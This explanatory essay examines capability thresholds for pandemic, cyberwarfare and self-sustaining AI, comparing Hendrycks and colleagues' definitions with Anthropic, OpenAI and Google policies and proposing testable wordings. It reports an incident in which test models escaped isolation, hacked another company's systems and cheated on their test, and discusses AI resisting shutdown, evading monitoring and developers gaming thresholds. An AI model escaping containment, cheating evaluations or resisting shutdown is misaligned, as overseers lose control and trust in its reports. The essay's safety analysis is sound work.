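# Pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI and self-sustaining AI as dangerous capability thresholds

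## Where the three definitions come from and what a capability threshold is

Pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI and self-sustaining AI are three kinds of AI system that could do harm on a very large scale. A pandemic AI could make new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic. A cyberwarfare AI could plan and carry out a long hacking campaign against things a country depends on, such as its power grid or banks. A self-sustaining AI could keep itself running indefinitely, get the money and computers it needs, and resist attempts to shut it down. AI developers and governments try to manage dangers like these with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they treat a system as able to contribute to severe harm unless someone adds safeguards.

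*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI and self-sustaining AI in one sentence each. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and his 32 coauthors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large claims for language models. Most of the paper is about how to define and measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at about the human level. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The test covers ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing,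 each worth 10% of the total score. By the paper's estimate, GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%.

The three definitions come near the end of the paper, in a numbered list of seven types of AI. Pandemic AI must be able to "engineer and produce new, infectious, and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic". Cyberwarfare AI must be able to "design and execute sophisticated, multi-stage cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure" (the paper's examples are energy grids, financial systems and defense networks). Self-sustaining AI must be able to "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". AGI is fourth, followed by recursive AI, which does all of AI research by itself and so produces markedly better AI; superintelligence, which far outperforms people in virtually every domain; and replacement AI, which does nearly all work,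 including physical work, better and at lower cost than people. Nothing in the paper indicates that the seven types will arrive in the order listed.

### Before or after AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues write that types of AI like these "can arrive before or after AGI". They state this in one sentence and don't argue for it directly, though the rest of the paper contains the material for an argument.

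A system counts as AGI only if it does well in all ten domains. GPT-5 has a "jagged" profile, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to take in something new and still have it later. A model with that zero cannot score above 90%, however good it is at everything else. But one of the memory tasks is remembering the plot of last week's film, which has no obvious use in attacking a power grid. A system could surpass the best human specialists in a dangerous field while its weak memory kept it well short of AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), argues that how general a system is and how able it is are separate dimensions, using the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

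A system could also reach AGI before any of the three thresholds, since well-educated adults generally cannot engineer a virus or bring down a bank's computers. The AGI score covers what such people commonly know and can do, which the paper describes as "cognitive abilities rather than specialized economically valuable know-how". It leaves out physical skills, which matter for producing a pathogen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions of AGI, finds that this definition also excludes autonomous agency, and self-sustaining AI is mostly a matter of acting without a human operator. So neither a score of 57% nor one of 100% would show whether a system was any of the three.

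The two matters are partly related, though. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a model's strengths cover for its weaknesses. For example, a model may use a very long working memory in place of long-term memory, or a search tool in place of reliable recall. When scoring AGI, they treat these workarounds as a kind of illusion, and they argue that long working memory fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An assessor of danger has to count what an AI achieves with such workarounds, such as a months-long intrusion it ran by keeping notes in a file. Where the workarounds fail, the lack of long-term memory should hold back self-sustaining AI more than the other two, since only that definition contains the word "indefinitely".

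The published scores are old. As of August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the paper listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and developers have since released much stronger models.

### From a type of AI to a threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues call their seven types "strategically relevant" but do not call them thresholds. They define AGI with ten scored domains, dozens of narrower abilities and sample questions for each, but they define pandemic AI in a single sentence. That sentence cites two sets of test questions, one on hazardous knowledge and one on virology. The sentences on cyberwarfare AI and self-sustaining AI have no citations. The paper gives no test or score for any of these three types.

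Using the definitions as thresholds requires settling several questions they leave open, such as whether an AI has "produced" a pathogen if it wrote the design and hired technicians made it, whether one success in fifty attempts is enough, and what has to happen once a system meets the definition. Read literally, the definition of pandemic AI also sets a much higher bar than company thresholds for biology. Those mostly concern how much a model helps a person make a weapon, whereas the definition describes a system that does the engineering and production itself. A model could be dangerous enough to need strong safeguards long before it met that definition.

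Before the October paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), a work on AI and national security, advised governments to tie policy to specific high-stakes capabilities instead of to AGI. It listed cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. The first two are recognizable precursors of cyberwarfare AI and pandemic AI, although expert-level virology falls well short of producing a new pandemic pathogen. Autonomous research became recursive AI in the October paper. *Superintelligence Strategy* is only a partial source for the three definitions because its list doesn't include self-sustaining AI, though it discusses "unleashed" AI agents elsewhere.

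The events of September 2026 make the advice look sound. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same more cautiously. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. If a law had been written to take effect "when AGI arrives", people would have disagreed about whether it took effect that month. People can also disagree about whether a model is able to attack a power grid, but evidence can settle that question.

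### The basic terms

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes many capability thresholds in full. A typical one, from Anthropic's 2025 policy, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This threshold describes what a model can do and includes no estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people would die.

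A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and size of harm that someone judges too high to accept. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Meta's policy uses the term "risk thresholds" but defines its high and moderate levels by how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario, so they are capability thresholds.

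That help is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI than with a stated baseline of other tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which nonexperts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If, for example, one person in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about one in three succeeded with the model, whereas 4.7 times the probability would mean almost one in two. The study measured written protocols, not laboratory work. CSIS also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, where models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing a multi-stage task.

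The baseline matters as much as the ratio. OpenAI's 2025 policy measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so everything that search engines and rival chatbots have gained since then counts toward the uplift. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already create. A model could therefore show large uplift under OpenAI's policy but add little marginal risk if competing models were just as helpful.

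Safeguards are measures that stop a capability from being used for harm. They include refusals, monitoring, access limits and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In a post on the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of its classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons.

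Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, using prompts, tools, training and computing time. It can change a result greatly. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, with the standard testing software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Still, an assessor cannot tell from a poor score alone whether the model lacks an ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

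### What a system can do, tends to do and is free to do

A model might know how to plan a break-in to a computer network, but refuse nearly every request to do so and run inside a product with no network connection. Its capability is high, its propensity (what it tends to do) is mild, and its deployment allows very little. All three October definitions contain the word "can", so they concern capability. A system that could bring down a power grid but always declines is therefore still a cyberwarfare AI. Its refusals help keep it from doing harm, but they may fail.

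Self-sustaining AI fits this reading slightly less well, because defending one's existence sounds like something a system is inclined to do. But because the definition uses the word "can", it also covers a system that could resist shutdown but never would. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, has developers define their risk tiers by capabilities and permits them to add propensities.

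CSIS draws much the same distinction between a model being dangerous and being misaligned, which means acting against the intentions of its developers and users. A model can be either one without the other. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved both. Models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Finding and using a previously unknown software flaw took capability, doing it to cheat was a matter of propensity, and a fault in the test setup gave the models a way out. Better isolation would have prevented the break-in without changing the models' capability. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, cannot enforce isolation or any other limit,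 so capability is almost all that matters.

### Thresholds in company policies since 2023

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic became the first company to publish one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research center on AI governance, counts eleven companies that have followed. Anthropic's policy rested on if-then commitments: if a model passed a stated level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish theirs. By December 2025 METR could compare twelve policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were among the most common subjects. Only some policies covered autonomous replication, the nearest established term to self-sustaining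 AI. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it listed autonomous replication as an area for research, outside the three categories for which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards for the first time in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union have meanwhile written rules that require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. But the thresholds proved hard to apply. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that preset levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May and published a further version of its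 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July. OpenAI met a similar difficulty in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

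## How to word a threshold so that assessors reach the same verdict

The threshold that OpenAI could not rule out for Astra in August 2026 concerns flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two careful assessors could watch the same model break into eleven systems and still disagree about whether eleven is many, what makes a system hardened, or whether the model acted without human intervention if an engineer restarted it twice. Since they already agree about what the model did, better wording would help them more than further testing.

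For assessors to apply a threshold consistently, it must specify who acts; which tools the AI may use; the baseline, if the AI is helping someone; whether the threat must be new; the target and scale of harm; how often the AI must succeed and at what cost; and whether testers leave its safeguards on.

### Who acts, and with which tools

The October 2025 definitions describe an AI acting alone, but company thresholds mostly concern help to people, and they differ over which people. OpenAI's High level for biology covers meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers much the same group. OpenAI's Critical level covers help to an expert, while Anthropic's higher threshold covers help to a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

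Novices are by far the largest group, so a model that helps them adds the most potential attackers. They are also easy to recruit for a trial. Experts are fewer and can already do harm, but with a model's help they might make weapons that nobody could make before. An AI acting alone removes the need for any willing and competent person. This case is also the easiest to score, because any success is entirely due to the AI, but an AI will probably cross this threshold last.

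The choice of tools can matter as much as the choice of actor. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity applies partly to a "tool-augmented model", and its Critical level for biology covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has testers add scaffolding (software around a model that lets it work in steps and use other programs) and extra computing time, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Attackers will use whatever tools exist, so testing the bare model would understate the danger. But the verdict becomes outdated when better tools come out.

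The definition of pandemic AI includes the word "produce" but does not list the equipment a model may use. A model that would be useless in an ordinary laboratory might meet the threshold if testers connected it to a fully automated one, because the laboratory would do much of the production. An assessor would need a list of permitted equipment, perhaps limited to what a private buyer could get for a stated sum.

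### The baseline

A threshold based on how much a model helps people needs a baseline, and the three companies have picked different ones. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in a footnote to its higher biology threshold, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Its lower threshold requires that a model "significantly help" people but gives no baseline. Google uses a world without generative AI but names no year.

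A large advantage of using a fixed year as the baseline is that it shows the total effect of many small increases. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous model. If assessors compare each model only with its predecessor, no release looks alarming, even though the chance has risen by 20 points after ten releases.

Fixed baselines are hard to use, though. Testers running a trial in 2026 cannot easily give the control group the internet of 2021, because search engines now answer questions with AI-written text. A fixed baseline also becomes worse at telling models apart over time, because eventually nearly every model beats it. Google's version avoids some of these problems by letting ordinary software and laboratory equipment improve on both sides of the comparison. But some protein-design software is itself generative AI, so assessors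 would first have to agree on which tools to withhold from the control group.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definitions have no baseline. They don't need one as long as the AI acts alone, but they may need one if testers allow a human helper.

### New threats, targets and scale

In biology, OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower threshold cover a model that helps a novice recreate a known pathogen. The definition of pandemic AI leaves this case out, because a pandemic AI must make *new* pathogens. It also leaves out an AI that recreates a known pathogen by itself. Under a literal reading, a system that brought back a pandemic virus that no longer circulates would not be a pandemic AI, although the result could be just as bad. That looks like a mistake in the wording. OpenAI avoids it at the Critical level by extending the autonomous case to any "regulated or novel biological threat".

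One reason to single out new threats is that existing vaccines and diagnostic tests may not work against them. Another is that designing a new threat takes more than the published literature. But novelty is hard to define, since changing a single letter in a genome makes the sequence new in some sense, and nobody can responsibly confirm novelty by having a model make such a threat.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI's Critical level requires novelty and the definition of cyberwarfare AI does not. One route to Critical requires attacks on zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and the other requires "novel strategies". A system that shut down a power grid using familiar methods and known but unpatched flaws would be a cyberwarfare AI, but might only reach High. A system that found zero-days in dozens of operating systems and browsers but could not plan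 a campaign would reach Critical without being a cyberwarfare AI. Assessors therefore cannot infer whether a system meets one threshold from whether it meets the other.

The target is also loosely defined. "Critical infrastructure" covers both a small-town water company with one technician and a national defense network. The definition requires only campaigns *against* such targets, so read literally, it would include an AI whose sophisticated campaigns all failed, though Hendrycks and colleagues surely meant successful ones.

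Anthropic reserves its higher biology threshold for weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, while Google specifies harm at a "severe scale" but gives no number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the minimum harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's and the European Union's rules, starts at more than 50 deaths.

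The definition of self-sustaining AI does not require harm, so a program that rented one server, paid the rent by doing honest translation work and kept a backup of itself might meet it. OpenAI's research category for autonomous replication requires the AI's illegal activities to collectively amount to severe harm. This requirement prevents false alarms over the translation program, but it delays the finding, because testers can show that an AI survives and earns money long before they can show that it does severe damage. A more useful definition would state how large a resource base the AI must hold and whose shutdown attempts it must withstand, since a cloud provider closing an unpaid account is a much weaker opponent than a government. The word "indefinitely" also needs replacing, because no test can run that long.

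### Success rates, costs and safeguards

None of the three companies' biology or cyber thresholds includes a success rate or a price per attempt, although the companies have written such conditions for AI research. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of the researchers' own, and Google asks whether AI could do a research team's work at roughly comparable cost.

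An employer wants a worker who succeeds nearly every time, but an attacker who can try again may need to succeed only once, so a threshold for attacks needs a different standard of reliability. If a system succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The threshold should also state the cost per attempt alongside the success rate. At $100,000 an attempt, a 25% success rate works out at $400,000 per success. A system that succeeds only 5% of the time at $10,000 an attempt costs $200,000 per success, so the less reliable system is cheaper to attack with, provided that failed attempts don't alert the victim.

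Assessors should test a model against a capability threshold with its safeguards off. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. A company can also change its filters overnight, which could change a verdict that depended on them even if the model stayed the same. Google defines its levels by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures" and assesses the remaining risk separately. OpenAI also separates the two, measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" and then asking whether the safeguards are good enough. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get, which a company needs to know when deciding on a release.

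It is still difficult to judge a model that never learned dangerous material because its developer removed that material from the training data. Whether this counts as a safeguard or a missing capability depends on how easily someone could restore the knowledge, so a careful threshold would specify how much retraining testers may do.

One of Anthropic's thresholds can't be assessed by testing the model alone, because it also depends on how the model is used. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic heads this part of its table "Capability or usage threshold". Two companies could run identical models, and only the one that relies heavily on its model and gives it extensive access to sensitive assets would cross the threshold.

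Assessors must also know whether they are judging a model or a company. Under Anthropic's threshold for AI research, it is enough for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published its finding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold. The next day, it announced that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Including "expect" gives earlier warning, but outsiders cannot test an expectation. The word "can" in the October definitions at least directs assessors to an existing system.

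### The wordings in force in 2026

In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, as current. Google's framework is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2025, and when OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it called the older document the foundation of its approach. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to define risk tiers themselves, so its row in the table contains no threshold text. OpenAI wrote its own tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework to meet that requirement.

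| Source | Closest to pandemic AI | Closest to cyberwarfare AI | Closest to self-sustaining AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Engineers and produces new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Designs and executes sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure | Operates on its own indefinitely, acquires resources and defends its existence |
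| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, to create known biological or chemical threats | Automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention | Develops working attacks on zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | None. A research category covers surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm |
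| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Same as Critical | Same as Critical | Exceeds the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring (exploratory) |
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain and use potentially catastrophic weapons. Higher: replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for novel ones | None | None. Nearest is the threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
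| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None. Nearest is a level for stealth and awareness of its situation at which Google cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control |
| EU code of practice | Developers define the tiers | Developers define the tiers | Developers define the tiers |

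The closest match to any of the October definitions is the second half of OpenAI's Critical level for biology, where an AI completes the full cycle with no human intervention. But OpenAI accepts a known pathogen if it is regulated, and does not require the pathogen to be capable of starting a pandemic.

The definition of pandemic AI doesn't settle whether a model qualifies if it designs a new pathogen and has it made by hired technicians who don't understand the purpose of their work. Half of OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the model to act autonomously, which using technicians rules out. The other half concerns experts, and the High threshold concerns known threats, so neither covers novices making something new. An assessor would presumably reason that a model able to guide novices this far could also help an expert, and call it Critical anyway. The model crosses Anthropic's higher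 threshold if a suitable team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Whether it crosses Google's threshold depends entirely on the estimate of harm.

The gaps in the table matter when companies report results. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI and one for automated research. None is for cyberattacks, so the statement that no Anthropic model has crossed a cyber threshold in the policy would be true but uninformative. Google's framework has no level for self-replication and mentions a model copying itself out only as something that good protection of the weights would prevent.

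OpenAI's autonomous replication category has a smaller gap. It covers only what an AI achieves without using capabilities from the other tracked categories, so an AI that acquired its computers by hacking might count as a cyber case instead. OpenAI's two documents also word the cyber level just below the top slightly differently. The substance is the same, but only the Governance Framework specifies that the model helps small organizations.

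### Precise wording or expected harm

A model reaches Google's cyber level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe ...". This wording doesn't specify the actor, the class of target or the kind of flaw exploited. Expected harm is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its probability. If D is the damage from one successful attack, n₀ and n₁ are the yearly numbers of attempts without and with the model, and p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success, the added expected harm per year is D × (n₁p₁ − n₀p₀).

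Tests of the model can help estimate an attacker's chance of success with the model (p₁), and perhaps without it (p₀), but estimates of the number of attackers and the damage need other evidence. Suppose two assessors agree that a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, but one believes such attacks are attempted once a year and the other believes they are attempted twenty times a year. Even if the model doesn't increase the number of attempts, their estimates of added harm differ by a factor of twenty, and their verdicts may differ too. Google has put a risk estimate inside a capability threshold.

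The broad wording covers routes to disaster that nobody has thought of yet, as well as the grid attack with familiar methods that might fall outside OpenAI's Critical level. It also doesn't go out of date when hackers change their techniques. But Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", which is a problem because the company making them also wants to release the model.

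Precise wording leaves assessors less room for interpretation but encourages developers to game the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes inflate scores by training on material close to the test, and they advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. With a dangerous capability, developers may want a low score instead. A developer could stop improving its test software once the model scores just below the threshold, or have an employee approve one step so that "without human intervention" no longer applies. Rephrasing questions would not catch either trick. The threshold would have to specify the minimum effort testers must make to elicit the capability and list the kinds of human help that don't count as intervention.

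Precisely worded thresholds also need revising, and revisions make verdicts hard to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A finding under the old wording may not hold under the new one, so anyone checking a company's record over time needs the old wordings too.

The best compromise is probably to fix the task and let the tests change. Hendrycks and colleagues do this for AGI by describing each task in words and letting testers use the best tests available. They treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but usually not sufficient. They accept that graders will differ and expect readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. This works for a reading test, since anyone can look at the questions, but less well for weapons, because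 testers have good reason to keep the details secret, and then only reviewers with access can check the grading.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not done much to ensure that different assessors would reach the same verdict. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed, and that actors may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that the framework omits the details of OpenAI's capability tests. So an outsider with only the published framework could not repeat either OpenAI's or Google's assessment, although OpenAI's thresholds are much more specific than Google's.

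### The cyberwarfare definition as a testable statement

The cyberwarfare definition might be worded as follows so that two teams could apply it separately. The numbers are illustrative, and others could be just as defensible.

> A system is a cyberwarfare AI if, with its safeguards off, it interrupts an essential service for at least 24 hours in 5 or more of 20 independent attempts. Each attempt takes place on an isolated, full-scale copy of the network of a national electricity, payments or military logistics operator, with human defenders on duty and the protections required of such operators on the date of the test. The system starts outside the network with a one-paragraph goal and must get through several separately defended stages. It may use any software the public can buy or download. Each attempt may last up to 30 days and cost up to $100,000, including computing. People may restart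 crashed machines and pay bills, but may not write code, interpret results or suggest what to do next.

The revised wording drops "sophisticated" because the requirements for defended stages and working defenders already set the difficulty. It replaces "against" with a requirement that service be interrupted, so failed campaigns don't count. It doesn't require novelty. It allows restarts because machines crash in any month-long test, and an assessor who treated a restart as human intervention could fail almost any system. The protections are those in place on the test date, so the threshold rises as defenses improve. This lets assessors test whether a system could damage infrastructure as it now stands, although a fixed date would make results easier to compare over the years.

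Five successes in 20, a rate of 25%, is enough for a system to count as cyberwarfare AI because an attacker can try again. Four attempts at that rate would probably bring at least one success and cost $400,000 in all. The cheaper system described earlier, with its 5% success rate, would almost certainly fall short of the threshold, even though an attacker could use it repeatedly too. This is a real but limited weakness of the rule, since defenders who have stopped several intrusions would be on alert for the next.

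Even with wording this detailed, honest assessors could disagree by chance. A system whose true success rate is exactly 25% has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least five times in 20, so two teams running the test separately would reach opposite verdicts 49% of the time. For a system with a true rate of 10%, they would disagree about 8% of the time.

A middle verdict makes assessors less likely to reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two or fewer successes mean "not crossed", three or four mean "cannot rule out, run more attempts", and five or more mean "crossed". The chance that one team finds the 25% system over the line while the other finds it under then falls to about 11%. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was a middle verdict. The OpenAI Governance Framework says the company treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Writing this rule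 into the threshold beforehand would prevent arguments about when it applies.

The rewritten statement also has drawbacks. Its target class leaves out water systems, hospitals and telephone networks, so a system trained to attack only those would not meet the threshold. Full-scale copies of national networks are expensive, and a developer that obtained one could train its model to do well or badly on it, so an independent body would have to build the copies and keep them secret. Most assessors will have only smaller test networks, and will have to use results from those to argue whether the full statement holds.

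The threshold also still covers only an AI acting alone. To set a lower threshold that covers help to an expert, testers could let experienced attackers work with the system for, say, 40 hours per attempt. They would also need to run the same attempts with equally experienced attackers who have only the tools available in a stated year, and whoever writes the threshold would have to specify how large a difference between the two groups counts as crossing it.

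## How to judge whether a system is a pandemic AI

Assessors can test a suspected cyberwarfare AI on a copy of a power company's network, but they can't test a suspected pandemic AI as directly, because a successful test would create the pathogen. Instead, they have to divide the definition into stages, gather evidence on each stage using harmless substitutes, and judge whether one system could complete them all.

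### Five stages

Making a new pathogen involves design, acquisition, construction, checking and production. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain, in which an attacker designs, builds and tests an agent, learns from the results and repeats the cycle until ready to release it. The definition of pandemic AI does not include release, so a system that could make a pathogen but had no way to spread it would still qualify.

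Design is mental work that an AI can do on a computer. Acquisition is partly mental, because someone has to know what to order, but it also takes money and willing suppliers. Construction and production need people or machines in an equipped laboratory. Checking takes both laboratory and mental work, since instruments take the measurements and someone has to work out why a result is wrong. Only an outbreak could confirm that a new pathogen would spread among people, so an assessor will always have to judge that from indirect evidence.

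A system's chance of completing all five stages depends most on its weakest stage. If the stages are independent and it has a 90% chance of success at each, it completes the whole sequence about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If its chance at one stage is only 5%, the total falls to about 3%, and perfecting the other four stages would raise it only to 5%. A superb score in design is therefore weak evidence that a system can complete the sequence. Attackers can repeat a stage that fails, but repeating it takes little time or money on a computer and much more of both in a laboratory.

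### Robots, contract laboratories and DNA orders

A robotic laboratory lets a model do physical work by writing programs. In a demonstration in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that had a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA. In *LabApprentice* (2026), a study of laboratory robotics, Anthropic's far stronger Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robot and the instruments, but the researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and decided whether each run had met its criteria. Robots reduce the need for manual skill, but people still have to stock the machines, notice spills and recognize ruined samples.

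Contract laboratories do skilled work for a fee, so a system that could describe the work, place an order and pay for it might not need its own laboratory. It therefore matters whether work by hired technicians counts as the AI's production. The technicians are also a risk to the attacker, because they may recognize what they are making.

Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and screen the requested sequences for signs of danger. CSIS notes that the US health department's screening framework dates from 2023 and that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Unlike a model's refusals, screening remains in place when someone steals the model. An assessor should therefore treat it as part of the environment the system has to operate in, like the human defenders in a test of a cyberwarfare AI.

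SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests whether models could defeat such screening. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests wrote the first answer to get full marks from SecureBio. SecureBio's reviewers were unsure that the answer would work in practice.

### Whether AI coaching can replace practice

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and often can't put into words. For example, an experienced technician can see that cells are unhealthy without being able to list the signs. Some researchers think beginners can't make biological weapons mainly because they lack this kind of skill, and that no amount of text can teach it. Others think an AI that is always available to look at photographs and diagnose each failure can do much of what a human mentor does. *Artificial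 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites work in which leading models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But a beginner may not be able to follow even accurate guidance, and the review calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed.

OpenAI assumes that hands-on skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It tests models on this with written questions, including a set of 60 multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. Astra got 63% right and declined to answer another 27%. To be cautious, OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which gives 90%. Excluding refusals gives 86%, still above the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

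Results on other test sets are less consistent. When asked to find faults in 52 unpublished procedures, Astra scored 48%, while a strong expert (the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs) scored 36%. On faults in common published procedures, Astra scored 41% and a strong expert scored 54%. This is odd, because a model that learned from text should do better on published procedures.

These tests can't settle the dispute, because they require written answers, and knowledge an expert can write down is only partly tacit. The tests cover advice that experienced people would give if asked, but not what they do without noticing. Only laboratory trials can show how much of laboratory skill falls into each category.

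The dispute also matters less for professional scientists, who already have the laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that people with university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is a reason not to judge the danger from novices alone.

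### The two question sets

The two sets of questions that Hendrycks and colleagues cite beside their definition of pandemic AI are both weak evidence about it.

The older set is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Li and colleagues released it in 2024 with 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes a version with 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biosecurity. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it. They also withheld 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, which suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for the withheld ones.

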